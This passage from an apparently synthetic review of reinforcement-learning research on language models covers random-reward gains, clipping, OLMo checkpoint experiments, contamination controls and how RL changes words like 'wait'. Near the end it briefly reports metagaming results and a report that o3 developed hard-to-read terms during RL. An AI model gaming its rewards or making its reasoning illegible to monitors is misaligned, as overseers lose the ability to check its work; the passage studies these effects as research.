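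To test this, they removed clipping in three ways, two of which made only one update per batch so that the clipping limit never applied. Random rewards then produced no reliable gain over 650 steps. But some runs without clipping reached high accuracy by chance, so clipping may make the gains more reliable without being necessary for them.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive an upper bound on how much clipping can change the training objective and conclude that the effect is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model more certain of its choices, but greater certainty alone doesn't improve accuracy.

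A small bias could still add up, because under random rewards the rest of the signal averages to zero. Suppose the noise in each update is 20 times as large as the bias. Over $n$ independent updates, the accumulated bias grows in proportion to $n$, but the accumulated noise grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so they become equal after $20^2 = 400$ updates. We therefore can't tell from a bound on the bias in each update whether it matters over a whole run.

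Chen and colleagues propose another explanation, that more accurate models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong responses for those rewards to reinforce. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ models, which is evidence that the effect is not unique to Qwen2.5-Math. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

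### Random rewards on OLMo checkpoints

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on checkpoints from OLMo 2's pretraining and mid-training. It used newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems, so memorized answers couldn't explain any gains.

| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 points | +0.5 |
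| End of pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Large | +26.8 |

They conclude that a model can gain the ability to improve from random rewards as its training progresses. This is good evidence that contamination isn't the only cause. However, the table shows the checkpoint with the largest gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

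Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. They did 16 runs of each combination.

| Source of the responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
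| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training model gained more from either set of responses, so Chen and colleagues' account, which attributes the difference to the quality of the responses, can't fully explain it. However, one run in the second row rose by 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point mean. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. The more robust finding may be that noise changes the mid-training model more, and sometimes improves it.

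Another experiment replaced the math questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every recorded test. The random tokens gave the model no problems to learn to solve. Training on the instruction may instead have made it more likely to use a procedure it already knew, such as writing out its steps and finishing with a readable answer.

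### A negative control for Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues say they built Olmo 3 RL-Zero partly because of contamination, since leaked test problems can make spurious rewards as effective as real ones. Training the same base model on spurious rewards is a negative control. If leaked answers drive the gains, benchmark scores should rise even with spurious rewards.

Mao and colleagues found that late Olmo 3 mid-training checkpoints improved on new problems under random rewards, so a rise in this kind of control wouldn't prove contamination. Flat scores in one run wouldn't rule it out either, because only four of eight runs reached high accuracy even at the OLMo 2 checkpoint with the largest mean gain. If each run has a 50% chance of a large gain, one run will miss the effect half the time, but four independent runs will all miss it only about 6% of the time.

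A control run that shows no gains is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that the gains under correct rewards depend on the reward and don't come only from the prompt, the output format or the update rule. Checking for leaked problems requires searching the training data, which is public for Olmo 3 but not for Qwen.

### Two pipelines from one base

The Olmo 3 release also shows how much the stages before RL matter. In RL-Zero, "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens, but in the 7B Think model, where RL followed SFT and DPO, it rose only from 3.9 to 4.5. Kou and colleagues found that RL-Zero increasingly dropped the comma after "Wait", while in Think the share written with the comma rose from 55.0% to 78.2%. Studying only one of these runs would therefore give the wrong idea of how RL changed the use of the word in the other.

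The two runs differ in more than their starting points. RL-Zero's math run used only math problems, while Think mixed four domains and used a language model to assign some of its rewards. Think also had much less room to improve on MATH-500 because it started at 90.0%, and it finished at 91.0%. Any of these differences might have limited the change in Think. Training the Think DPO model on RL-Zero's math problems and rewards would isolate the effect of the starting point.

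RL after SFT can also change how often the word appears. Kou and colleagues found that its rate rose from 1.56 to 2.58 in Phi-4, about as large a relative increase as in MiMo after SFT, but only from 2.79 to 3.21 in Light-R1. Some SFT-then-RL recipes, including Olmo 3's, therefore seem to change marker use only slightly, while others change it more.

Most models that people use were trained with a pipeline closer to Think's than to RL-Zero's. Zero RL is better for studying what RL can do to a base model, but the writing probably changes more visibly in those runs than it does when an ordinary reasoning model goes through RL.

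### Model size and task

Most of the open runs used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero had 671 billion. But growth in response length isn't limited to small models. Responses got longer at every size of Open-Reasoner-Zero and in Ring-Zero's trillion-parameter model, even if a rising length limit contributed to the growth in Ring-Zero.

Other results change with model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, Kou and colleagues found that the frequency of "wait" fell from 1.31 to 0.86 per 1,000 tokens between the base and post-trained 2B models, but rose from 0.93 to 2.94 in the 9B models. It also fell at 0.8B and rose at 4B. Size may not be the cause, because the developer may have trained the small models differently. Either way, researchers can't assume that a change seen in the smallest model goes in the same direction in larger ones.

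Shao and colleagues also found that random rewards tended to help smaller models less, and they suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that RL can bring out. If so, small open runs may understate how much of a large model's improvement comes from abilities it already had. But a larger model might also learn more from correct rewards, so that share could be higher or lower than in small runs.

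The choice of task can matter as much. Mao and colleagues took one OLMo 2 checkpoint from 462 billion tokens into pretraining and trained it with correct rewards on two tasks. It reached 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts but 8.5% on grade-school arithmetic. A failed math run is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't ready for RL on other tasks.

Math checkers also accept fewer bad responses than code tests or LLM judges do, and language mixing rarely shows up on English questions. A set of runs on English math will therefore tend to show less misbehavior and less language mixing than reasoning RL produces elsewhere.

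### The lack of repeated runs

Each open checkpoint series that Kou and colleagues studied comes from a single training run. More checkpoints from the same run wouldn't show how much a second run would differ, because they would all be affected by the same chance events early in training.

The random-reward experiments show how serious the problem can be. If half of all runs improve greatly and the rest don't, two groups that each train one model will get different results half the time, even with identical code. This may explain some of the conflicting results in the literature. For example, Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes reduced performance.

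Runs with correct rewards seem to vary less. All four of Mao and colleagues' runs with correct rewards from the end of OLMo 2's pretraining rose from 2.5% to between 61.5% and 90.5%. One run would be enough to show that training works from that checkpoint, but not whether to expect 65% or 90%. Similarly, a single run can probably be good evidence that responses can get longer or checks more frequent, but it is weak evidence for the size of the change and even weaker evidence for the step at which it begins.

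### Frontier training

The leading AI companies now train models to use tools and complete long tasks, as well as to solve short problems with a stored answer, sometimes with rewards from other models. These companies also have far more computing power than open projects. Kou and colleagues say their study did not test RL at this scale, other domains, other languages or rewards for individual reasoning steps.

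Tool use could change where a behavior appears. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to invent the output of its own code, but a model with a working interpreter can run the code to check its answer. Such a model might check its work more often through tool calls as training goes on, while its use of words like "wait" stays flat or falls. A researcher who reused the keyword lists from the open math runs would miss this increase in checking.

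Large closed runs may also produce behaviors that researchers have hardly tested for in open ones. Kou and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o3 developed hard-to-read terms and used them more often as RL went on. Like OpenAI's results on metagaming, this report can show that a behavior occurs in frontier models, but not whether the scale, the tasks, the rewards or the earlier training caused it.

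### Which results carry over?

The best argument for learning from open runs is that some of the effects they show follow from the algorithm. For example, GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses with identical rewards, whatever the model's size, and its length bias comes from how it averages the loss. Researchers can test such effects in a small model with little compute and expect them in a larger one that uses the same update rule.

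These runs may not be representative, because the algorithm doesn't determine which behavior grows. The same training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code and Qwen2.5-7B write less, and Olmo 3's two pipelines had very different effects on the use of "wait". An open run can therefore show how RL amplifies a habit without showing which habits another model will have.

Some findings have at least held in more than one family:

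| Finding | Families | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rewards improve math accuracy | Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Olmo | Early pretraining checkpoints |
| Responses grow longer during zero RL | Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Math | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; partly gibberish in Mistral-7B |
| Zero RL rarely introduces "wait" | Qwen, Mistral | One Qwen3-4B run |
| Random rewards can raise accuracy | Qwen, Llama, Olmo | Most Llama and OLMo 2 models in *Spurious Rewards* |

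The first finding is the best supported, since it holds for several algorithms and on problems the models couldn't have memorized. The last is the least predictable, because it can depend on the prompt, the checkpoint and the random seed even within one model family.
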